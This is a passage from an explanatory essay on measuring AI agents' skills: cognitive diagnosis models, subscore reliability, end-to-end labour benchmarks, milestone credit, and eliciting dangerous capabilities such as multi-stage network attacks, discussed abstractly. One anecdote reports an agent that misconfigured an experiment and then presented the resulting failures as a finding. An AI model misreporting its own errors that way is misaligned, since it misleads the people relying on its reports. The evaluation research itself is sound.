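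The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty and rises as ability grows. With several abilities, the usual version replaces the single ability θ with a weighted sum of them, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

This changes the diagnosis of, for example, an agent that passes 10% of the tasks at every level. Under DINA with a guess rate of 0.1, the agent evidently lacks perception and passes only by guessing, and we can't tell whether it has the other two skills.

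Now suppose abilities add up with equal weights, and the three levels have difficulties of 0, 1 and 2. An average agent, with 0 for each ability, passes 50% of the static pages, 27% of the frontends and 12% of the full-stack sites. The agent in question is far below average on static pages but close to average on full-stack sites. Under the additive model, this is possible only if its other abilities are above average, and the estimates are −2.2 for perception and +1 for both interaction and system building. So an evaluator using the additive model would call the agent's system building good, while one using DINA would decline to judge it.

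Neither rule fits every task. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimated which skills thousands of language models had and looked at two test questions that each involve two skills.

| Question | Models with both skills | First skill only | Second skill only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a series of book trades | 74% correct | 33% | 22% | 10% |
| Writing an Urdu dialogue within a word limit | 93% correct | 97% | 42% | 12% |

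The book question fits DINA fairly well, although a model with one skill still does two or three times as well as a model with none. For the dialogue question, skill with word limits is enough by itself, so DINO, a relative of DINA that replaces the "and" with an "or", would describe it better.

Building a website probably involves both rules. Skill with databases can't help an agent see what is in a picture, so an "and" rule, which requires every capability, seems right for perception. But an agent can make up for careless coding by testing its work thoroughly, so an additive rule is more plausible there. An evaluator who fits only one kind of model won't see how much the diagnosis depends on that choice.

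### Diagnosis models for language models

Since 2025, several groups have used models of this kind to turn language models' scores into skill profiles. These are four of the larger attempts.

| Work | Models tested | Questions | Skills | Who made the Q-matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang and colleagues | 30 | 210, on accounting and finance | 70 | Three finance experts |
| Zhang and colleagues | 41 | Three mathematics benchmarks | 35 | A language model, with expert checks |
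| Liu and colleagues | 2,765 | 903, on competition mathematics | 28 | Software grouped similar questions, then the results revised the table |
| Arda and colleagues (SkillEval) | 3,811 | 9,523, from five benchmarks | 100 | A language model, then software merged similar skills |

Only *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) fits DINA itself. *From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method partly inspired by DINA. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) and SkillEval replace DINA's formula with a small neural network that takes degrees of skill as input. The network can learn how skills combine, but it is designed so that more skill never lowers the predicted chance of success.

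The usual test of such a profile is whether it predicts which answers are right among those not used to build it. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Zhang and colleagues report AUCs of 0.80 to 0.89 on new questions from the same benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 on questions from another mathematics benchmark. SkillEval reaches 0.82 when its data include other models' answers to the question and 0.72 when the question is new.

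These figures are respectable, but they are weak evidence that the skills are real, because good prediction doesn't require a skill profile. On questions that other models had answered, an ordinary item response model that gives each language model a single ability score reached an AUC of 0.86, better than SkillEval with 100 skills. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the simpler model learns each question's difficulty directly from the answers, while SkillEval estimates it from the text.

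In another experiment, Arda and colleagues predicted which questions 200 new language models would answer correctly, first without seeing any of the models' answers and then with all 7,618 available. The average AUC for each model rose only from 0.68 to 0.69, so knowing which questions are hard worked almost as well as also having the model's answers. The answers helped more in predicting overall scores, reducing the average error on a benchmark from 9.5 percentage points to 4.2.

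Arda and colleagues also tested directly whether their skill estimates contain more than general ability. The estimates correlated at 0.73 with accuracy on new questions that need the skill. When they adjusted for each model's overall accuracy, the correlation was 0.35 on the skills with enough questions. It was 0.135 when they adjusted for accuracy on each of the five benchmarks, and 0.02 when they adjusted for accuracy on 38 subtasks. So a developer who has scores by subtask would learn very little more from the 100 estimated skills.

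The results of Liu and colleagues raise a similar doubt. Ranking models by their average skill estimate gives almost the same order as ranking them by raw accuracy, with a correlation of 0.96. Liu and colleagues take this as support for the estimates. It does rule out gross errors, but 28 copies of the total score would pass the same check, so it doesn't show that the estimates measure separate skills.

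Their fitted rates are also far from those in the worked example. The average guess rate was 0.15, and a model with every required skill still got an average question wrong about half the time. With a slip rate of 0.5, each failure multiplies the odds in favour of a skill by 0.5/0.85, or 0.59, compared with 0.22 in the worked example. Five failures in a row would give odds of 14 to 1 against the skill, rather than about 1,800 to 1. Slips this common may also mean that a model can partly have a skill, since it can solve ordinary equations and still fail at the hardest ones.

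### Rating how much each task demands

A Q-matrix records only whether a task requires a skill. ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") also records how much of that skill the task requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote rules for 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the social sciences. The rules describe levels from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". A language model then applied them to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

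Running a system on these questions shows how its success falls as each demand rises, which gives its ability level on each scale. In a four-scale example from Zhou and colleagues, a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because its second ability is 2 and the question needs 4. Its surplus on the third scale doesn't make up for this, so this simple reading works like DINA with graded abilities.

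The method has an advantage when there are few agents to compare, because a system's ability levels depend only on the ratings and its own answers. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models and report that predictions from the demand ratings beat those from two less transparent methods, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reuses the ratings to estimate, before a model answers, how likely it is to fail.

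One of ADeLe's 18 scales, called volume, covers difficulty that comes only from size, as when an exercise has ten easy additions that must all be right. Rating websites this way would help an evaluator separate the size of a full-stack site from the skill it requires. But ADeLe has no scale for reading images, so someone would have to write and test new scales for the three stages.

Measurement layouts apply a similar idea to agents that act. Burden and colleagues introduced them in 2023 and tried them on agents from a competition in a simulated arena, where the agents had to find food. The researchers describe each task by features such as the size and distance of the food, and specify which capability each feature tests. A statistical model then infers an agent's capabilities from its successes and failures. Zhou and colleagues object that approaches of this kind are hard to scale, because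 experts have to design the model and annotate the tasks.

In benchmarks where agents build websites, a layout could separate capabilities that a plain Q-matrix can't, because tasks that all need the same three capabilities can need them in different amounts. One site might have crowded pictures and a simple database, and another plain pictures and a complicated database. An agent that fails mostly on sites with crowded pictures probably has trouble with perception. This works only if the demands vary independently, and in Vision2Web the number of pictures and the number of tests rise together from level to level. An evaluator would therefore do better to compare sites within a level.

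### Mistakes in the skill table

All these methods depend on someone correctly stating what each task requires. Arda and colleagues had three engineers check 780 of the skill-question pairings in SkillEval, and a majority accepted 83.6% of them. The check could find listed skills that a question doesn't need, but not needed skills missing from the list.

Leaving a required skill out of a task's label can do more harm. Suppose a designer labels a repair task "interaction alone", but the agent has to recognise an icon to do it. An agent that is good at interaction but poor at perception will tend to fail. With the slip and guess rates from the worked example, three such failures give odds of about 91 to 1 against the agent having the interaction skill, even though it does.

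Experts can agree very closely on a Q-matrix when each question is written to test a known concept. Kuang and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.937, far above the figures for people who trace failures in agents' records. But their experts wrote three questions for each of the 70 concepts, and nobody writes a full-stack website task around one concept. Three questions per concept are also few. With the example's rates, one right answer and two wrong ones leave odds of only 2.5 to 1 that the skill is missing.

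Liu and colleagues used the results to revise the table that assigns skills to problems. In one problem, two quadratic equations share a root, and the solution uses the equation *r*³ = 1. The text-based grouping had put this problem under complex numbers, and the revision moved it to "solve equations" and "range of functions". The first label is a clear improvement, but finding the range of a function plays no obvious part in the solution. The procedure selects skills that fit the pattern of answers, and those skills may have the wrong names.

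A fixed table makes the estimates repeatable. When Arda and colleagues retrained SkillEval from different random starting points, its estimates for each skill correlated at 0.96 between runs. The dimensions of a rival method without named skills hardly correlated between runs, reaching only 0.10 to 0.43 even after the best possible rotation. But a wrong table would also give stable estimates, so this result can't show that the skills are labeled correctly.

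The profiles also don't transfer well to unfamiliar work. When Arda and colleagues trained SkillEval without two of the five benchmarks, its AUC on questions from those two was 0.47, no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues' success across benchmarks is less surprising because all three of their benchmarks test mathematics.

### Few examinees, and many of them related

AI benchmarks usually have more questions than models, unlike school tests, which usually have many more pupils than questions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) estimated two parameters for each question from only 24 models' answers. It assumed in advance that extreme values were unlikely, which makes the estimates steadier but more dependent on that assumption.

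Without such an assumption, the calculation can fail. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) explains that if a question divides the tested models perfectly into strong and weak, the estimate of how sharply it discriminates between them grows without limit. A perfect split is more likely in a small sample.

Vision2Web's main experiments had 193 tasks and 16 combinations of model and scaffold. Fitting DINA would require estimating a slip rate and a guess rate for each task, 386 rates in all, from 16 results per task. Using one slip rate and one guess rate per level would reduce the number to six, but it would treat all tasks at a level as equally hard.

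Large collections of models contain less information than their size suggests. Many of the thousands of models on public leaderboards are variants of a few base models, such as Llama and Qwen, and are likely to share strengths and mistakes. The relationships between skills also differ between model families. Arda and colleagues looked for pairs of skills where models with the first skill usually have the second, but models with the second don't usually have the first. For any two families, only 9% to 31% of the pairs found in either appeared in both. A statistical model fitted mostly to Llama variants may therefore give inaccurate estimates for an agent built on a different base model.

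The number of tasks also matters. In simulations by Liu and colleagues with 30 skills, 1,000 questions and slip and guess rates of 0.3, the method judged about 98% of single skills correctly, but it got all 30 right for only 51–61% of examinees. With 2,000 questions, that share rose to 92–94%. Half of the simulated questions required just one skill, which makes skills much easier to separate than in most agent benchmarks.

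### Faults that repeat

The models also assume that an examinee's slips are independent of one another, given the examinee's skills. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems systematically break this assumption because their mistakes depend on the wording of a question, the settings and the surrounding text. An agent's mistakes also depend on its scaffold. If the scaffold shrinks every screenshot, the agent may fail every task with small print for the same reason.

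Suppose a broken login makes five tests of a website fail. DINA counts each failure as separate evidence of a missing skill, so with the rates from the worked example, the five failures multiply the odds that the agent lacks the skill by (9/2)⁵, or about 1,800. If one slip caused all five failures, the correct factor is 4.5. An evaluator can reduce this overcounting by treating each site as one observation, or by leaving out tests that an earlier fault kept from running.

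### Agents so far

Researchers have applied item response theory to agents, but mainly to separate the model's ability from the scaffold's. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) adds the two abilities together, subtracts the difficulty of the task, and fits this formula to public results from four programming benchmarks. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) also includes a term for how well a particular model and scaffold suit each other.

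In 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, Bulut attributes 88% of the variation in ability to the model, 8% to the scaffold and 4% to the pairing. When both the model and the scaffold appeared in the data from other runs, the method predicted the score of a new run to within 4.1 percentage points on average. This is useful for choosing an agent, but the method gives each agent only one overall ability, which would be lower whether the agent was weak at perception or at system building.

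The same study shows that sparse results can mislead. On SWE-bench Verified, 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. Using all the runs, Bulut finds that scaffolds account for 38% of the variation in ability. Among the 35 runs where models and scaffolds properly overlap, the share is 14%, with an interval from 2% to 39%. An evaluator who estimated three skills instead of one ability would face this problem for each skill. For example, if a model had been run in only one scaffold, the evaluator couldn't tell whether a perceptual weakness belonged to the model or to the software that prepares its images.

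SkillEval and the other three diagnosis studies in the table use exam-style questions or short written tasks, and Arda and colleagues list tool use among the gaps in their coverage. VIGIL looks like a good agent benchmark to start with, because half of its episodes test one skill each. But its stricter score also requires a correct final report in every episode. Reporting then affects every score, as perception does in cumulative levels, so an agent that often fails to report, such as InternVL3.5-38B, would seem to lack most of the other skills too. To avoid this, an evaluator could fit the statistical model to the state of the room and treat the report as a separate result.

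## When is one end-to-end score better than a profile of levels?

Whether to use one end-to-end score or a level profile depends on the decision it will inform. A company that wants an agent to build online shops mainly needs to know how many shops each candidate can finish. It doesn't need to know why a candidate lost, but a developer who has to improve that candidate does. Forecasters and safety evaluators also care about finished work, but often about work that agents can't finish yet, and scores on parts of that work may give an earlier indication of progress. The choice also depends on how many tasks the evaluator can run, because dividing a benchmark into levels makes each score less precise.

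### The cost in precision

Suppose an agent passes half of a benchmark's 300 tasks. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300), or 2.9 percentage points. If the benchmark has three levels of 100 tasks and the agent passes about half at each, the standard error of each level's score is 5 points. A diagnosis relies on the difference between two levels' scores, and because both contain error, the standard error of the difference is √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 points.

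| Quantity | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on all 300 tasks | 2.9 | ± 5.7 |
| Score on one level | 5.0 | ± 9.8 |
| One agent's drop between two levels | 7.1 | ± 13.9 |
| Difference between two agents' drops | 10.0 | ± 19.6 |

The last row is too pessimistic if both agents attempt the same tasks, because some of the error then cancels out. But to measure a drop as precisely as the overall score, an evaluator would need 600 tasks per level, or 1,800 in all. With 100 tasks per level, a drop of 40 points is obvious, but a drop of 10 could easily be chance. Readers often can't tell whether a reported drop is large enough to rule out chance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 16% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

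### When a subscore is worth reporting

School examiners have the same problem when they report marks for parts of a test, called subscores. Haberman's *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (2008) proposed a way to decide whether subscores are worth reporting. A pupil's true subscore is the average mark the pupil would get over many equivalent versions of one part of the test. An examiner can estimate it from the pupil's mark on that part or from the pupil's total mark. The subscore adds value only if the mark on the part gives the better estimate. The total can give a better one because a mark from a few questions is noisy, and the total draws on many more.

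Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, work through the case of an imaginary trainee teacher who takes a real test with 30 questions in each of four subjects. She gets 12 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, and 75 overall, where the average is 78.6. The two estimates of her true mathematics score are far apart:

from the subscore: 19.4 + 0.85 × (12 − 19.4) = 13.1

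from the total: 19.4 + 0.31 × (75 − 78.6) = 18.3

Both formulas move her estimated mark towards the average, because an extreme mark is usually partly luck. The 0.85 is the reliability of the mathematics mark, and the 0.31 is calculated from the reliabilities, spreads and correlations of all the marks.

Haberman's test compares how much each estimate reduces the mean squared error, on a scale from 0 (no better than giving everyone the average) to 1 (perfect).

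| Subject | Estimate from the subscore | Estimate from the total |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Only the mathematics mark is a better guide to a trainee's knowledge of the subject than the total mark, whereas for science the total mark is better. A weighted average of the subject mark and the total mark does better than either, reaching 0.83 for science and 0.87 for mathematics, so an examiner who wants to report subscores can use it to improve them.

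Most real subscores fail this check. Sinharay (2010), in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, applied it to 25 tests in use, and 16 had no subscore that added value. In the other nine, which averaged at least 24 questions per subscore, only some of the subscores did. In simulations, a subscore needed about 20 questions and a correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85, after correcting for noise, to add value.

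A profile based on fewer questions can be seriously misleading. Sinharay and colleagues cut the teachers' test into three short versions, each with ten mathematics and ten science questions. Of the 384 people who did well in mathematics and badly in science on the first version, only 68% scored higher in mathematics than in science on the second. Of the 373 who showed the opposite pattern on the first version, only 49% scored higher in science on the second.

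The same calculation works for three levels of 100 tasks each. If each level score has a standard error of 5 points and the levels are equally correlated, the reliability of a level score depends on how much the compared agents differ.

| Spread of agents' true pass rates (standard deviation, points) | Reliability of a level score | The level score beats the total if true scores on the levels correlate below |
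|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

When agents range from very weak to very strong, level scores are usually worth reporting. But a buyer is likely to be comparing a few leading agents with similar scores. For these, the total is often a better guide than the level scores, even to performance on a single level.

Evaluators should not apply Haberman's test mechanically to agents. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that the test relies on estimates from a sample and ignores how much they vary by chance. This is a bigger problem with 15 agents than with thousands of trainee teachers. *Identifying Examinees Who Possess Distinct and Reliable Subscores* (Rios, 2016) notes that subscores can be useful for particular groups even when they add nothing for the whole sample. An agent with a very uneven profile could be such an exception.

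The test also covers only differences between examinees. If every agent scores 40 points lower on full-stack sites than on static pages, the level scores add no information beyond the total. A developer would still want to know about the 40-point gap, but could find it in the benchmark's published averages without testing a new agent at every level.

### How much do benchmarks measure the same thing?

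The table above shows that the correlation between levels is crucial, and scores on AI benchmarks tend to correlate strongly. Researchers study this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities, or factors, that would explain why scores rise and fall together. For example, Shi, Lin and colleagues found a general factor across 54 agent benchmarks. Zhu analyzed the scores of 96 configurations of recent models on twelve benchmarks, including tests of professional work and tool use. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share.

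*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also finds that one factor explains most of the variation in scores, 75% among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the figure at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, although one of the five, a test of writing code, has a correlation of only 0.04 with a sixth benchmark, which tests hard general knowledge.

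The number of factors depends partly on the analyst's rule for when to stop adding them. Zhu reports that Maimon and colleagues used a more permissive rule in *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) and found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. The correlations also depend on which models an analyst compares. New models are better than old ones at nearly everything, so a sample that includes both will show a strong general factor even if models of the same age have different strengths. Kearns adjusted scores for model size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), and Zhu reports that the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu adjusted for release date instead, and the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the interval for this drop includes zero.

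To measure what a profile adds, Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, a simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and a profile of three factors explained 81%. The profile did slightly better with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees. A buyer or forecaster would therefore lose little accuracy by using the average.

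The levels of one benchmark probably correlate even more than separate benchmarks do, because they share a type of task, a scaffold and a grader. *WebCoder* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some data from within one level, Vision2Web's frontend level, where it tested 15 models. Their visual and functional scores correlate at 0.88, or 0.81 without two models that never delivered a working site. Part of this correlation arises because a site that doesn't start gets zero on both scores.

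Averages over many models can still hide a large weakness in one. In the same results, GPT-5 passed 64.7% of functional tests, almost as many as Claude Opus 4.8 (65.9%), but its visual score was only 23.3, compared with 59.1 for Opus. The correlation across models doesn't help a developer working on GPT-5, who needs to know that its sites work but look wrong.

### Judging whole paid projects

An end-to-end score can measure exactly what a customer pays for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 freelance projects, such as animations, architectural drawings and product designs. Professionals had already completed them, and half had taken more than 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Three people compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage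 of projects where the agent's work is judged at least as good as the professional's.

Mazeika and colleagues first gave evaluators a detailed checklist for each project. They found that a design could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards, so they switched to a single overall judgment. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, which is very high for a judgment about design.

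For a company deciding whether to hand over freelance work to an agent, the agent's automation rate is more useful than any set of scores on perception or planning. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

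End-to-end scores are much less useful near zero. The original 2.5% represents six projects, and the agents in second place completed five, so the first ranking was mostly chance. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked evaluators which of two agents' attempts was closer to being acceptable, and turned the answers into Elo ratings, as in chess. These ratings separated the agents better, but they don't show why the agents failed.

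The evaluators' written comments partly explain why the agents failed. Mazeika and colleagues drew on about 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. A benchmark without levels can provide a rough diagnosis if graders write down their reasons. A developer could fix many of the corrupted files fairly quickly, but fixing poor quality would probably require a better model.

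The rise in the score also isn't due to better models alone. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and access to more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The end-to-end score doesn't show how much each of these changes contributed.

Even these projects are tidier than most jobs, because they exclude work that requires talking to the client or being part of a team. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect agents to become more useful as their scores on the index rise, but argue that its tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that agents could take over whole professions.

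### What isolated stages leave out

To test one stage alone, a designer has to supply the rest of the task in finished form. SCOPER-bench, for example, provides a perfect executor, so no agent has to control a robot arm. This makes the result easier to interpret but removes any difficulty that arises between the stages. In the Remote Labor Index, one common fault in agents' work is a house whose appearance changes from one picture to the next, even though each picture might pass a test by itself. VIGIL's combined tasks may also involve difficulty between stages, since agents did worse on them than their scores on the single skills would predict.

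A profile also covers only the stages that someone has written a test for. Of the 64 benchmarks that Chen and colleagues examined, only five explicitly assess whether an agent can anticipate the effects of its actions, and only three assess whether it can verify the outcome. An agent needs both abilities to complete an end-to-end task, even if nobody has listed them.

Tests of separate skills might miss some of the mistakes agents make in research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading agents tasks from their own research institute, Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment on other models, but it set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. The agent could have passed separate tests of programming and report writing and still made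 this mistake, because avoiding it required connecting a strange result with a setting it had chosen earlier.

Designers can't necessarily recover these difficulties by sorting whole projects into levels by length. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success did not fall as projects took professionals longer. Transcribing a piece of music may be quick for a professional but beyond current agents, while agents can finish in minutes some programming projects that would take a person hours.

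### How profiles turn into one number

Users of a benchmark with levels often still want a single ranking. The Vision2Web leaderboard of He and colleagues has an "Overall" column beside the columns for the three levels. A single score like this depends on how much weight each level gets. The original experiments gave these averages for two models under OpenHands.

| Model | Static pages (100 tasks) | Frontends (66) | Full-stack sites (27) | Equal weight per level | Equal weight per task |
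|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.7 | 43.2 | 34.1 | 40.7 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.8 | 35.2 | 17.2 | 36.1 | 43.4 |

GPT-5 scores higher overall if each level has the same weight, and Gemini 3 Pro scores slightly higher if each task does. The right weighting depends on the reader's needs. A company that needs complete sites should look only at the full-stack column, where GPT-5 scores twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro. That column is the least precise, though, because it has only 27 tasks.

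Dou and colleagues simplified the profile in another way, by reporting only the frontend level. This was reasonable because they had trained their model, WebCoder-27B, to build frontends. It scored 62.4, compared with 41.1 for Qwen3.8-27B, the model from which they trained it. Qwen's own report gives Qwen3.8-27B an average of 62.9, but that average covers all three levels and comes from a different scaffold and judge. Readers who see only the benchmark's name might compare 62.4 with 62.9 and wrongly conclude that training had made the model slightly worse.

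The average also doesn't show where WebCoder improved. 48.5% of Qwen3.8-27B's sites started, compared with 80.3% of WebCoder's, and sites that didn't start scored zero. If the pictures and tests are spread evenly over the sites, the sites that started averaged about 85 for Qwen3.8-27B and 78 for WebCoder. The whole gain may therefore come from more sites starting, although the sites that started for Qwen3.8-27B may have been the easier ones. Dou and colleagues publish the percentage of sites that started, which is more useful for diagnosis than the split between appearance and function.

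Lower levels also become less useful as agents improve. Zhu cites a study in which nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, so their scores no longer distinguish the best models. Suppose one agent scores 98, 80 and 40 on three levels and another scores 98, 60 and 20. The gap between their averages is about 13 points, but it would be 20 without the lowest level. If the maintainers remove that level, new averages will be lower than old ones even though no agent has become worse. Hong and colleagues similarly dropped a simple chart-drawing task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it.

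Time and money also affect the choice. Evaluating one project on the Remote Labor Index takes a person 11.4 minutes on average, so having three people judge each of 240 projects takes about 137 person-hours per agent. In the July tests, agents could spend up to $50 per project with most models and $150 with Claude Fable 5, which comes to a maximum of $36,000 for Claude Fable 5 on the full set.

The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to save on human evaluators. The judge ranked the models well, but it put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, while human evaluators put it at 6.25%. Such a judge may be good enough for choosing between two models, but not for estimating how much work either can do. Programs can grade many isolated tasks cheaply, so a developer might run those tasks every week and run whole projects only before a release.

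### Credit for milestones

A compromise is to keep the whole task but give credit for each part the agent completes. Dou and colleagues did this in a second benchmark, Webdev-Bench. Its 40 projects contain 188 requirements, which the agent receives one after another, and 1,125 checks that it never sees. A requirement passes only if all its checks get the top grade, and the main score is the average share of requirements that pass. The checks run at the end, so an agent loses credit if a later change breaks something that used to work.

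The score depends heavily on the size of a milestone. Each requirement has about six checks, and each project about 28. If an agent passes each check 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will satisfy 74% of requirements (0.95⁶) and complete 24% of projects (0.95²⁸). An evaluator could truthfully report 95%, 74% or 24% for the same work.

Milestones are useful to forecasters because they show progress before any task succeeds. Suppose a project has five independent, equally hard parts that must all succeed. The success rate on each part would only have to rise from 48% to 84% for the success rate on whole projects to rise from 2.5% to 41.3%, as it did on the Remote Labor Index. Someone tracking the parts would have seen steady progress while the end-to-end score was still close to zero. Real projects don't divide so neatly, and the accuracy of a forecast from the parts depends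 on its assumption about how they combine.

Scores for partial progress also help improve an agent. While training WebCoder, Dou and colleagues used checklists to estimate how far each stretch of work had advanced the site, and rewarded the model accordingly. When they instead rewarded every stretch of a run equally, the model's final score on Vision2Web's frontends was 52.6 rather than 62.4.

People may mistake partial credit for partial readiness. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria Epoch AI would use to judge an employee's work, but Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. The agents may have met mostly the easier criteria, such as suggesting promising research directions, and missed harder ones, such as turning a direction into an experiment someone could run. The same two models completed only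 about a fifth of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. The two results aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ, but they show that it would be unwise to read 65% as two thirds of the way to automation.

### Judging whether a dangerous ability is near

When the task is dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network, a low end-to-end score can be falsely reassuring. Suppose two agents have the same low chance of completing an attack that has five stages and succeeds only if all five do.

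| Agent | Success at each stage | Whole attack | Whole attack if the weakest stage rises to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% at four stages, 10% at one | 8% | 77% |
| B | 60% at all five | 8% | 12% |

Fixing one weakness may be enough to make agent A dangerous, while agent B needs to improve at everything. An evaluator who saw only that both agents scored 8% would have no reason to worry more about A.

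Safety evaluators therefore try to bring out a model's best performance, a practice they call capability elicitation. METR (2024), an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, advises evaluators to use the best-performing version of the model and scaffold, then sort the remaining failures into "spurious" bottlenecks, which someone could easily fix, and "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. Qwen3.8-27B's websites are a harmless example of what may be a spurious bottleneck. In Dou and colleagues' tests, more than half of them never started, but the ones that did scored very well.

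How much effort an evaluator should put into such repairs is an open question. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests aiming for roughly the improvements a motivated bad actor would make, but acknowledges there is always some way to raise a score further. METR hopes a small, experienced team could do a reasonable job within a month.

Evaluators will never find every repair, so *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating measured capabilities as lower bounds and keeping a safety margin. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing both at the skill level where an ability becomes dangerous and within a margin of it. A benchmark with levels suits this because success just below the dangerous level can serve as a warning.

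Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake. METR's guide warns that they will overestimate a model if they treat real failures as spurious. If no change of scaffold can fix Agent A's weak stage, its chance of completing the attack stays at 8%. Partial scores make this mistake tempting, because four excellent results out of five look like near success. If evaluators raise the alarm every time they see such results, developers and governments may stop listening.

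The best way to settle a particular case is to attempt the repair and rerun the whole task. If agent A's success rises from 8% to about 77%, the bottleneck was spurious, and the evaluator has an end-to-end result that doesn't depend on assumptions about how the stages combine. If serious attempts fail, the bottleneck is more likely to be real, though someone with more time or a better idea might still find a fix.
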